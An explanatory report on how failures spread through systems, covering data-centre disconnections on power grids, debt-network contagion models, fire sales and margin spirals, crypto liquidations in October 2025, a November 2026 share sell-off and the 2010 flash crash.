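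Both sets of automatic equipment worked as designed. The switches operated to restore the line, and the counting programs protected computers from an unreliable supply. No single site's response was dangerous, but many sites used similar rules and reacted to the same dips. The grid's planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for such a large loss of demand. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports it. The frequency returned to normal in about four minutes, and NERC judged that neither the voltage change nor the frequency change had threatened the grid.

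The 2024 disconnection was a common shock, since the sites reacted to the line faults and not to one another. A larger disconnection on 22 July 2026 may have included contagion. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other eastern states, reports that a failed line led data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two groups. PJM reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

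The evidence for contagion is still preliminary. In the timeline published with *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the second group left 67 seconds after the first. But the failed line's switches had also tried twice more to reconnect it, 15 and 10 seconds before the second group left. Those attempts could have caused new voltage dips, so some of these sites may have reacted to the line instead of to the first group's departure. Voltage records from the individual sites could settle the question.

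American regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for such large computing sites by the end of 2026. Wharton expects it to be 2027 before rules specify which voltage disturbances a site must tolerate without disconnecting.

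## When losses pass along unpaid debts

A program that buys goods on credit creates a debt as well as an order. If the charger wholesaler can't pay the factory in full, the factory may fail to pay its own suppliers. Most research on how unpaid debts spread losses is about banks, because they lend to one another heavily and supervisors in several countries collect records of the loans. Each lender's net worth, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is its buffer against losses.

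### Who pays what

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each firm pays when several firms are short of money at once. Each pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

payment = min(debts, outside assets + payments received).

Outside assets are everything a firm owns except its claims on other firms in the network. A firm that cannot pay its debts in full pays each creditor the same fraction of what it owes them, and its shareholders get nothing.

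Suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes D 80. Their outside assets are 110 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C, so everyone can pay at first. Then A loses 70 and pays B its remaining 40. B now has 60, its own 20 plus the 40 from A, and pays all of it to C. C now has 90, pays D the full 80 and keeps 10.

| Firm | Buffer at the start | Loss reaching the firm | Loss absorbed | Loss passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
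| A | 10 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The three buffers together absorb the original loss of 70. A and B fail, but D loses nothing. C would fail only if A lost more than 80, the sum of the three buffers. Even if A lost all 110, D would lose just 30.

An analyst can solve a chain of debts from one end to the other, but debts often run in circles. If C also owed money to A, A's payment would depend on C's, which would depend on B's, which would depend on A's. Eisenberg and Noe showed that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. To find it, the analyst first assumes that everyone pays in full, works out who would fall short, reduces those payments and repeats until the payments stop changing. *Banks as Tanks* (2017) shows that firms reach the same result without a central planner if they repay as fast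 as they can. Central banks now use models inspired by Eisenberg and Noe's in their stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with severe losses, according to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025).

Circular debts can also multiply the unpaid amounts. If two failed firms each owe half of their debts to the other, a shortfall of 1 at the first leaves the second 0.5 short, which leaves the first another 0.25 short, and so on. The shortfalls add up to 2, although creditors outside the pair lose only 1 in total. This is the same sum that gave 1/(1 − R) for failures.

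### Rare but very large cascades

Other models replace the exact payments with a simpler rule. In a model that Duncan Watts published in 2002, a node fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds a threshold. Watts proposed it to explain how fads and rumours spread, as *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) notes, but the rule also suits lenders that can absorb only a limited number of defaults. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours fails after one of them (20%) does, while a node with 20 neighbours fails only after four of them do.

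Watts called a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour can bring it down. A single failure can spread widely when many vulnerable nodes link up into one large group. This requires an intermediate number of links, because a network with too few is in pieces and one with too many has hardly any vulnerable nodes. For a random network in which every node has the same threshold, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives 1/k as the upper limit on the threshold for wide cascades, where k is the average number of links per node. The limit is 25% when k is 4.

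Most failures may not spread far, even where wide cascades are possible. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulations that start with one randomly chosen node in a network of 10,000. Near the edge of the range where wide cascades occur, the whole network failed in only a small percentage of runs.

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, working paper 2008, journal version 2010) applied this reasoning to banks, whose thresholds depend on their balance sheets. Suppose a bank has lent 100 in equal parts and has a buffer of 22 against losses. With four borrowers, one default costs it 25 and ruins it. With ten borrowers, it survives two defaults and fails at the third. Gai and Kapadia concluded that contagion may be very unlikely but extremely widespread when it occurs. They also warned that a system's past resilience to large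 shocks is a poor guide to the future. The next shock may start at a bank whose lenders have thinner buffers.

Their model assumes that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. Actual losses have usually been smaller. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) cites an average loss of 30% of a failed bank's assets in the United States in the mid-1980s, plus 10% in administrative and legal costs. But recovery can be too slow to help a lender that needs the money within days. The creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that failed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their money by 1999.

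The model also treats banks as roughly alike. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) gave them unequal numbers of links, as real banks have. This made the system more resilient to the failure of a random bank but less resilient to the failure of the most connected one, much as in Motter and Lai's networks. Larger buffers at a few big banks made contagion significantly less likely in highly connected systems.

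### Whether more links help

Suppose ten banks each have a buffer of 20, and one of them fails, leaving 90 unpaid. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, each loses 10 and survives. If the banks instead form two separate groups of five, and the failed bank borrowed equally from the other four in its group, each of those four loses 22.5 and fails.

With 270 unpaid, the dense network becomes the worse of the two. Its nine lenders lose 30 each and every bank fails, whereas in the divided system the five banks in the other group are unharmed. The nine lenders in the dense network can survive a loss of up to 180, their combined buffers, but all of them fail if it is larger.

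Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved a more general result of this kind, using a variant of the Eisenberg and Noe model. *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) summarises their finding that highly diversified systems are less prone to contagion than sparse ones after small shocks, but more prone after large ones. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, question the variant's assumption that failed banks pay outside creditors before other banks, an order that keeps more of each loss inside the network. In practice, banks and outsiders often hold the same kinds of debt, so ranking creditors by type is hard to justify.

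Counting links also mixes up integration and diversification, which Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) separated in *Financial Networks and Contagion*. Integration is how much a firm depends on other firms, and diversification is how many firms it spreads that dependence across. A bank that raises its lending to other banks from 10% to 40% of its assets becomes more integrated. If it divides the same loans among twenty borrowers instead of two, it becomes more diversified.

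Some diversification connects the network enough for failures to spread, but a great deal of it leaves each firm only slightly exposed to any other. Integration makes a firm more sensitive to other firms' failures and less sensitive to losses on its own investments, so a first failure becomes less likely but has larger consequences.

### How often debts alone spread failure

These models show that wide collapse is possible, but they don't show that it could happen with real banks' balance sheets. Glasserman and Young tested this by asking whether a group of banks is more likely to fail through contagion or through the banks' own separate losses. In one of their examples, a central bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, each with a buffer of 5 to absorb losses. If the central bank loses 80, its buffer absorbs 10 and the other 70 becomes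 unpaid debt. Outsiders lose 50 and each small bank loses 5, which uses up its entire buffer.

Contagion therefore reaches all four banks only if the loss exceeds 80. If each bank is equally likely to lose any fraction of its outside assets, independently of the others, the chance of such a loss is 47%. The chance that all five banks fail from their own losses is 61%. These probabilities are unrealistically high, but the comparison shows how much of a loss leaves the network when a bank owes most of its money to outsiders.

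Glasserman and Young then used data from a 2011 stress test of European banks. For the 50 largest banks, other financial institutions held an average of 14.9% of each bank's debts. A typical bank could not bring down a group whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own. The links between banks added at most 1.75% to average losses. This limit is 0.01/(1 − 0.43), where 0.01 is the highest chance that any bank fails from its own losses and 0.43 is the largest share of any bank's debts held by other institutions.

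The limit applies to average losses, so a ruinous cascade could fit within it if it were rare enough. It also rises with the risk of failure, to about 17.5% if each bank has a 10% chance of failing. The proof excludes loss distributions in which a few enormous losses dominate. The stress test didn't report how much each bank had borrowed from others, so Glasserman and Young assumed that each had borrowed as much as it had lent.

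Upper reviewed more than 15 simulations, most of them based on data from real banking systems, and concluded that contagion through loans between banks is probably rare but could destroy a sizeable part of a banking system. In the worst simulated case for Germany, banks holding 76% of the system's assets failed. Guarantees from the state and from other banks reduced this to 15%. Netting, which leaves only the difference between what two banks owe each other, brought the figure below 10%, but an Austrian study found that netting had little effect.

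A Dutch simulation produced losses almost as large as the German ones, but only when it treated all other European banks as a single bank and had that bank fail. The failure of one Dutch bank destroyed at most 7% of the system. The worst cases for Belgium, Italy and the United Kingdom were between 16% and 20%. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger.

Many of these researchers didn't know which banks had lent to which, so they assumed that each bank spread its loans as evenly as possible. Upper expects this assumption to understate the chance of contagion and overstate its severity. Most of the simulations also began with the failure of one bank, whereas most banking crises begin with a shock that hits many banks at once. In Austrian simulations that included such shocks, contagion was rare compared with failures caused by banks' other losses, but much more likely once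 those losses had weakened the banks.

Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though Herstatt's collapse arguably came close to causing such a failure. This is weak evidence of safety, because governments often step in first. In one sample of 104 bank failures, almost three quarters involved a bailout. Firms outside finance may be more exposed, since a single customer's debt can be large compared with a supplier's net worth. Upper cites Jorion and Zhang (2009), who found evidence of direct contagion among such firms. So the low estimates for banks can't be assumed to apply to wholesalers and factories.

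### Losses beyond the debt itself

Bankruptcy destroys value through legal fees, delays and interrupted business. Glasserman and Young model this as an extra loss proportional to the amount a failed firm can't pay. Suppose that in the chain from A to D, each failed firm loses a further 0.5 for every 1 it is short. A's shortfall grows from 60 to 90, so B receives only 10. B then has 30 against debts of 90, and the extra loss of 30, half of its 60 shortfall, leaves it with nothing. C receives nothing, fails too and pays D only 5 of the 80 it owes. D loses 75, more than A's original loss.

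With an extra loss of 0.1 instead of 0.5, C would survive with 0.4 to spare. Upper reports a similar jump in one Austrian simulation, where bankruptcy costs below 10% hardly changed the results but higher costs made contagion much more frequent and severe. Glasserman and Young consider 0.5 large, and in their European data it raises the limit on how much the links can add to average losses only from 1.75% to 4.2%.

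Lenders can also spread trouble by withdrawing money from firms that are still solvent. In a simulation by Müller (2006), which Upper describes, all Swiss banks recalled their loans to one another at once. Every bank was solvent at the start, but about 20% of them, holding just over half of the system's assets, lacked the cash to repay immediately. By the end, banks with almost 90% of the assets had run out of cash, but insolvent banks held just under 5%. Depositors can also react to loans between banks. When a cooperative bank in India failed, the banks that had lent it more suffered larger withdrawals.

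A lender may also have to record a loss before anyone defaults, because a loan to a weakening borrower is worth less. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that such write-downs caused about two thirds of banks' losses from their trading partners' weakening credit in the 2007–09 crisis, while actual defaults caused only one third (cited in Glasserman and Young). Forced sales add further losses, which can reach firms that never lent to the seller.

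The investment bank Lehman Brothers had trouble borrowing for months before it failed in September 2008, as lenders grew worried about its debts. According to Upper, no major institution failed because of direct losses on money Lehman owed it, though government support may be part of the reason. But those losses set off a run on large money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by investors much like cash. Uncertainty about who else had lost money also nearly stopped financial firms from lending to each other. The simulations Upper reviewed would probably have missed this, because the banks in them did nothing to protect themselves as their borrowers weakened.

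## When prices carry the failure

A firm's unpaid debt harms its creditors and, through them, their own creditors, while a forced sale can harm anyone who owns the same asset. A sale is forced when a rule, loan or risk limit requires it regardless of price.

Suppose a fund has borrowed to buy shares in a shipping company, and its lender demands the money back. The fund sells in an hour what it would normally sell in a month, and the price falls 4%. A pension manager's program has a rule to cut any holding that loses more than 3%, so it sells too. The price falls again, and a trader who bought the same shares with borrowed money gets a margin call, a demand for a larger deposit, which he can meet only by selling. The three have never dealt with each other, but the other two would have kept their shares if the fund had kept its own, so this counts as contagion under the counterfactual test.

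### The feedback between prices and forced sales

The size of the fall depends on the price impact, which is how far the price moves when somebody sells a given amount, and on how much owners must sell for each unit of price fall. Multiplying the two gives the feedback, g.

For example, selling $1 billion of an asset might lower its price by 0.3%, and each 1% fall might force owners to sell $2 billion. Then g is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by another 0.6%. If bad news lowers the price by 2%, owners must sell $4 billion, which takes off a further 1.2%. That forces sales of $2.4 billion, which take off 0.72%, and so on. The total fall is the first fall plus g times the total fall, which gives

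total fall = first fall/(1 − g).

With a first fall of 2% and g = 0.6, the total fall is 5%. The news causes 2 percentage points of it, and $10 billion of forced sales causes the other 3. The total comes from the same sum that gave 1/(1 − R) for failures, but g measures price falls, so it can be high in a market where nobody has gone bankrupt.

Suppose market makers withdraw half of their offers. Selling $1 billion then lowers the price by 0.6%, and g doubles to 1.2. The successive falls grow from 2% to 2.4%, 2.88%, 3.46% and so on. The formula gives minus 10%, which is meaningless because the series has no finite sum.

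Real falls end because conditions change. The forced sellers may run out of the asset. If they own only $20 billion of it, they have sold everything by the fourth round, and the price has fallen 14%, with 2% from the news and 12% from their sales. The fall may stop sooner if investors with cash and no loans decide the asset is cheap, since their buying restores liquidity and lowers g. A central bank may lend to the sellers, or an exchange may pause trading, as one did for five seconds in the crash of May 2010.

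In March 2026, some sellers began to run out of shares to sell. War between the United States and Iran had made share prices more volatile, and many funds automatically sell shares when volatility rises. The bank Nomura estimated that these and other rule-based funds had sold about $108 billion of shares since the start of the month, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Volatility Funds Flip the Script on March Selloff* (2026). Their holdings had been lower in only 20% of Nomura's past observations. Nomura's strategist Joanna Wang thought the steepest selling was over, although the bank's models indicated that the funds could still sell another $48 billion by the end of April if volatility rose sharply.

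The formula's main weakness is that it treats g as constant. Many owners have similar limits, so a 2% fall may force few sales while a 3% fall forces many. Price impact also changes during a fall, partly because the fall drives away the traders who supply liquidity.

### Why liquidity disappears

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) attributes this loss of liquidity to the way traders borrow. In the paper's model, speculators buy when customers want to sell and hold the securities until other buyers arrive. The speculators borrow most of the price and pay the rest, the margin, from their own capital.

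Suppose a speculator has $1 million of capital and the margin is 10%, so she can hold $10 million of shares. If the price falls 4%, she loses $400,000. Her remaining $600,000 supports only $6 million of shares, but she still holds $9.6 million, so she must sell $3.6 million. Her sales lower the price further and cause more losses. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral. If the lender also raises the margin to 15%, her capital supports only $4 million, and she must sell $5.6 million. When falling prices lead to higher margins in this way, the loop is called a margin spiral.

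Lenders raise margins after a large price fall because they can't tell whether bad news or a temporary lack of buyers caused it. Whatever the cause, a large move makes them expect more large moves. If they knew that buyers would soon return, they could safely ask for less margin, because an unusually low price has room to recover.

In the model, a loss of one dollar by the speculators moves the price by 1/(k − l). Here k depends on the margin and on how strongly customers respond to the price, and l combines the effects of rising margins and of losses on existing holdings. When l is positive and smaller than k,

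1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

The first term is the direct effect, and each later term is one more loop of the spiral. Each term is l/k times the one before, so l/k is the model's version of g.

Together, the two spirals add more to the first fall than the sum of their separate effects. On its own, a margin spiral with g = 0.3 adds 43%, and a loss spiral with g = 0.4 adds 67%. When both operate, g is 0.7 and they add 233%.

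The model also allows the price to jump where the simple formula has no solution. In one numerical example, a security worth 120 has two stable prices: 120, where margins are low and speculators can buy everything customers want to sell, and about 94, where margins are too high for them to do so. After speculators lose 150, they no longer have enough capital to keep the price at 120, so only the lower, illiquid price remains stable. The price doesn't fall to zero, because customers want to sell less as it drops.

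Brunnermeier and Pedersen point to Russia's 1998 default, which shook financial markets around the world even though the losses it caused were tiny compared with the value of American stocks and bonds. Such episodes fit the model but don't measure k or l, and a general loss of confidence could have produced much the same pattern.

### Shared holdings

Forced sales can also spread losses from one asset to another. If a bank loses money on property and sells its bonds to pay its debts, the sale lowers the value of bonds held by a second bank that owns no property.

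Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues modelled this kind of contagion in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (2012; journal version 2014), using a network that links each bank to the assets it owns. In their model, a bank does nothing until its losses exceed its net worth, and then it sells everything. Each bank's investments are worth 20 times its net worth, so a 5% loss on them wipes out its net worth. Selling a tenth of an asset lowers the asset's price by a tenth.

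The main simulations had 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets and began with a 35% fall in the price of one asset. A bank that had divided its money equally among six assets would lose 5.8% and fail, while one with eight assets would lose 4.4% and survive. Caccioli and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted a cascade as wide if more than 5% of banks failed.

Wide cascades occurred only at intermediate levels of diversification. When banks owned few assets each, too few of them had assets in common for the losses to spread. When they owned many, no single price fall could ruin them, and each bank held too little of any asset for its sales to matter much. Just below the upper limit of this range, wide cascades were very rare, but those that did occur ruined almost every bank. Gai and Kapadia found the same combination of rarity and severity in networks of loans.

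At each level of diversification, no wide cascade occurred below a certain ratio of investments to net worth, and better-diversified banks could borrow more before reaching that ratio. Crowding, meaning more banks for the same number of assets, helped losses spread when banks held few assets in common, but it protected banks at high diversification because each one then owned a smaller share of every asset.

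Caccioli and colleagues also calculated a version of the reproduction number from the banks' holdings. Wide cascades could occur whenever it was above 1, but some occurred when it was below 1, because the calculation leaves out the combined effect of several banks' sales. A supervisor who relied on this number alone would therefore sometimes judge a dangerous system safe.

How far such results apply depends partly on the assumption about how selling moves prices. In normal trading, price impact grows more slowly than the amount sold, roughly as its square root, because new offers to buy arrive between sales. Caccioli and colleagues assumed a steeper rule because there may be no time for new offers to arrive in a fire sale. Their model also omits outside buyers, which makes it too pessimistic, and sales by solvent owners, which makes it too optimistic.

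Solvent funds had to sell in August 2007, when many funds that chose shares by similar statistical methods cut their holdings together. These funds were linked mainly by their similar choice of shares. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns on one of these statistical strategies between 3 and 14 August with the price path that a model predicts when everyone using it tries to sell at once.

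### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Some investors follow rules that make them sell as prices fall, even if they have no debts. Portfolio insurance, popular with large American investors in the 1980s, was one such rule. A program sold stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the index) when share prices fell and bought them back when prices rose. This protects a single investor at modest cost, as long as other traders will buy the futures.

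On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 23%. Many accounts blame portfolio insurance, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that market makers' shortage of money also contributed. By the end of that day, 13 of the firms responsible for keeping an orderly market on the New York Stock Exchange had no money left to buy shares. One New York bank raised its margin from 20% to 25% for some borrowers, and another raised it from 25% to 30% for all of these market makers. The deposit on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that month.

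The two explanations are compatible, because portfolio insurance increased the quantity that owners had to sell, while the market makers' difficulties increased the price impact of each sale. Since g is the product of that quantity and the price impact, halving either one would have halved g, so nobody can divide the blame into separate percentages.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a third explanation, from Gennotte and Leland (1990), in which a market becomes fragile because traders don't know how much of the selling comes from portfolio insurance. Traders may then mistake automatic sales for a sign of bad news and refuse to buy. During the crash, share prices also fell steeply in many countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, which counts against giving it most of the blame.

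### Funds that rebalance every day

Leveraged funds follow a simpler rule. Such a fund aims to return a fixed multiple, L, of an index's return each day. With assets of A, it needs investments worth LA, which it gets by borrowing or by using derivatives. If the index returns r in a day, the investments become worth LA(1 + r) and the fund's own assets become A(1 + Lr). To keep the same multiple for the next day, the fund now needs investments worth LA(1 + Lr). The difference is

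L(L − 1) × A × r.

A fund that keeps its investments at three times its own assets holds $30 billion of investments when its own assets are $10 billion. If the investments fall 5%, to $28.5 billion, its own assets fall to $8.5 billion. Three times that is $25.5 billion, so the fund must sell $3 billion. If the investments rise 5% instead, it must buy $3 billion.

A fund that bets against the index must trade in the same direction as a leveraged fund that bets on it rising. With L = −3, the multiplier L(L − 1) is 12, compared with 6 for L = 3. A $10 billion fund with L = −3 must therefore sell $6 billion after a 5% fall, even though it has made money. The two kinds of fund add to each other's sales instead of cancelling them out.

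The threefold fund must sell $0.6 billion for every 1% fall, so if selling $1 billion lowers the price by 0.3%, the fund contributes 0.18 to g. But leveraged funds usually rebalance once a day, near the close, so this loop is slower than a series of margin calls. New money from investors can offset the sale. If people put $1 billion into the threefold fund after the 5% fall, it needs another $3 billion of investments, which cancels the $3 billion it would otherwise have to sell.

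### Crypto exchanges, 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges operate day and night and automate every step from the margin check to the forced sale. Their most heavily traded contract is the perpetual future, a bet on a coin's price with no expiry date. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives a maximum position of 125 times the deposit behind it, compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock-index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

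A trader who deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 on a rising price loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. The exchange therefore liquidates (closes) the position earlier, perhaps after a 9% fall. But if the price drops 12% before the exchange can find a buyer, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short.

On 10 October 2025 the American government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high. According to Blockworks, the data company CoinGlass puts the total at $19.2 billion, over $9 billion more than in any earlier episode. That total measures the size of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller.

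The announcement was a common shock, but part of what followed was contagion through prices. Many traders on the Binance exchange had used USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, as their deposit. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that when USDe's price crashed on Binance, the exchange's program reduced the value of these deposits and pushed thousands of accounts below the required minimum. Some of those accounts would have stayed solvent if Binance had also used prices from other exchanges.

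When liquidations can't cover the losses and an exchange has used up its insurance fund, it turns to auto-deleveraging. Each perpetual future has two sides, so when one trader loses on a falling price, another gains. The exchange closes some of the winners' positions to cancel out those of the bankrupt losers. Most exchanges rank the winners by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and start at the top of the list. According to Chitra, the exchange Hyperliquid did this more than 40 times in about ten minutes and closed $2.1 billion of positions.

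Auto-deleveraging can slow the price spiral, because the exchange no longer has to find a buyer in a falling market. It can also expose traders to losses they had hedged against. A trader who owns $1 million of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall is protected whichever way the price moves. If the exchange closes the bet, he still owns the bitcoin while its price is dropping. *gone in 60 seconds*, a commentary on the crash by the law firm Seward & Kissel, warns that the rest of such a trader's portfolio may then be liquidated.

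Researchers disagree about how much the winners lost. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more of their profits than it needed to cover its shortfall. Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*, object that closing a position at a fair price takes nothing from its owner. They cite an analysis by Jia and others, who found that Hyperliquid closed the winning bets near the market's low point, so their owners kept gains that the rebound would have reduced. Results differed from trader to trader because Hyperliquid closed positions in several waves. Campbell and colleagues do criticize Hyperliquid for tending to close whole accounts with little regard for how much their owners had borrowed. Partial closures, starting with the most indebted accounts, would have lowered the exchange's expected shortfall.

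The feedback in such a crash is hard to measure. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the branching as "subcritical", meaning R for liquidations was below 1, even though the market as a whole changed abruptly. But Binance no longer publishes detailed records of its liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) had to use five-minute totals of open positions and trades to examine seven bitcoin crashes between 2022 and 2025. These totals show that traders' positions shrank, but not which closures forced others.

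### The sell-off of November 2026

American share prices fell sharply on 5 November 2026 and again in the week that ended on 20 November. Democrats who wanted slower data-centre construction and closer oversight of AI companies had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Investors already doubted that AI spending would earn enough to justify the companies' share prices. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell more than 6% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. An index of smaller American companies fell about 4.5%, and shares in heavily indebted companies fell around 4%.

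Traders at Goldman Sachs said hedge funds had bought shares during a rally the day before and quickly sold some of them. The traders thought that most of the pressure came from sales of broad "macro" products rather than individual shares, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). Shared holdings may have helped the fall to spread. That week the research firm PivotalPath warned that the ten largest multi-strategy hedge funds increasingly owned the same securities, so a simultaneous exit could hit many of them at once, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *خسائر أسهم التكنولوجيا تربك صناديق التحوط وتمحو مكاسبها السنوية*. Caccioli and colleagues modelled this kind of overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that one fund's sales forced another to sell.

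In the second, larger fall, the S&P 500 lost 8.6% in a week. The chipmaker Nvidia had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and news of an inquiry into its accounts came out late in the week. Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, found no single event that could explain so large a fall and described selling that seemed to cause more selling.

Goldman Sachs estimated that trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, had sold $57 billion of shares in the month to 21 November. It estimated that by then their bets against American shares exceeded their holdings of them by $19 billion. The bank's models predicted further sales of $28.6 billion over the next week if prices rose, $65.8 billion if they stayed level and up to $80.6 billion if they kept falling. Ta Nea's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) and Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta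 az egyik legnagyobb befektetési bank* (2026) both give these figures, and Ta Nea credits Bloomberg with the report.

The last two scenarios differ by $14.8 billion, so most of the expected sales were a delayed response to falls that had already happened. Once such a fund gets a signal to sell, it keeps selling until it reaches a preset limit, as etnet's *【外圍經濟】股市反覆太快，高盛料商品交易顧問未來數天或拋售680億美元股票* (2026) explains. On 25 November, etnet reported a new Goldman Sachs estimate of $68 billion in sales over the next five trading days, about as much as in the five days to the end of the previous week. That is hard to reconcile with $57 billion for a whole month, unless the two estimates cover different markets or dates.

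Other automatic sellers added to the fall. *Was folgt auf den Kursrutsch der letzten Woche?* (2026), a German market commentary, describes funds that had to reduce risk because volatility had risen. They sold many kinds of asset, and gold and copper also fell by almost 10%. Dealers who had sold put options, which protect the buyer against a falling price, had to cover their own risk by selling more index futures as prices dropped. Many of these options expired on 20 November, so the commentary forecast that this pressure would ease.

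Margin calls probably explain less of the fall. In Taggart's *Market Mayhem* (2026), the portfolio manager Lance Roberts points out that American investors' margin debt had already fallen to $1.45 trillion in October, 3.6% below its June record. But October's total can't show how many margin calls lenders made in November. People sold too. On 20 November, customers of the broker Robinhood, which owns the outlet Kawa writes for, sold more individual shares than on any other day of the year so far. Their net purchases the day before had been their second-largest ever.

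These sums are small relative to the whole market. Nomura put the assets of volatility-linked, trend-following and similar funds at about $1 trillion in April, when the companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $55 trillion. The $57 billion of sales was about 0.1% of that $55 trillion. Sales of this size can still move prices when few investors want to buy, but Goldman Sachs's published estimates cover only quantities. Without the price impact, nobody can calculate g for November or how far prices would have fallen on the news alone.

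None of these accounts attributes any of the selling to AI agents, and nobody appears to have shown that such agents played a part. The worries about AI concerned the companies that build and supply it. The programs the strategists describe follow fixed rules about price trends, volatility and hedging, as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

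## What flash crashes show about a single faulty order

The sales of November 2026 came from many programs over many days, so no one can trace the fall to one order. A flash crash is a large price fall that happens within minutes and then mostly reverses. Its cause is easier to trace because regulators can collect a record of every order sent in that short time, and because the quick recovery suggests that the fall had little to do with what the assets were worth.

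Some flash crashes involve no faulty order. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to send a false alert about explosions at the White House. That was a common shock, meaning it affected many traders at once. When the trouble starts with one firm's order, investigators can ask what failed first, how the problem reached other traders and what stopped it.

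### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The American regulators of share trading and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the best-known case. Their staffs published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* in September 2010, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary.

Share prices were already falling that day because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, an investment manager started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a further fall in its shares. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded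 in the previous minute, with no minimum price or minimum duration for the sale. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same manager had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs whose selling also depended on price and time.

The manager meant to sell that quantity, and the program followed its instructions. The fault was in the instructions, which used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and resell them to one another several times, volume might reach 60,000. The program then sells 5,400, even though no new investor wants to keep any.

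Much the same thing happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts, reaching a combined holding of about 3,300. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. The futures price fell 3% in those four minutes. Then, in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts around. The price dropped another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

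Arbitrage traders carried the fall into the share market. These firms buy where something is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is dearer. As the futures became cheap, they bought them and sold the shares in the index, or shares in a fund that tracks it. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) show how far prices were below the previous day's close:

| Time (p.m.) | S&P 500 index | Fund tracking the S&P 500 | Dow Jones index |
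|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.81% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 | −4.35% | −4.45% | −3.91% |
| 2:45–2:47 | −8.58% | −10.12% | −9.16% |

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Market makers had programmed their systems to stop after a sudden price move, and their staff now had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected faulty data. Others worried that the exchanges would later cancel trades, which could leave a firm with only one of two trades meant to offset each other. Many firms withdrew entirely. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, then met almost no genuine offers to buy. Some of these sales went through at stub quotes, absurd prices that market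 makers posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

Most prices had recovered by about 3:00, and the main indices closed roughly 3% down. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. This reversed the most extreme losses, but fear of such cancellations had already helped drive buyers away.

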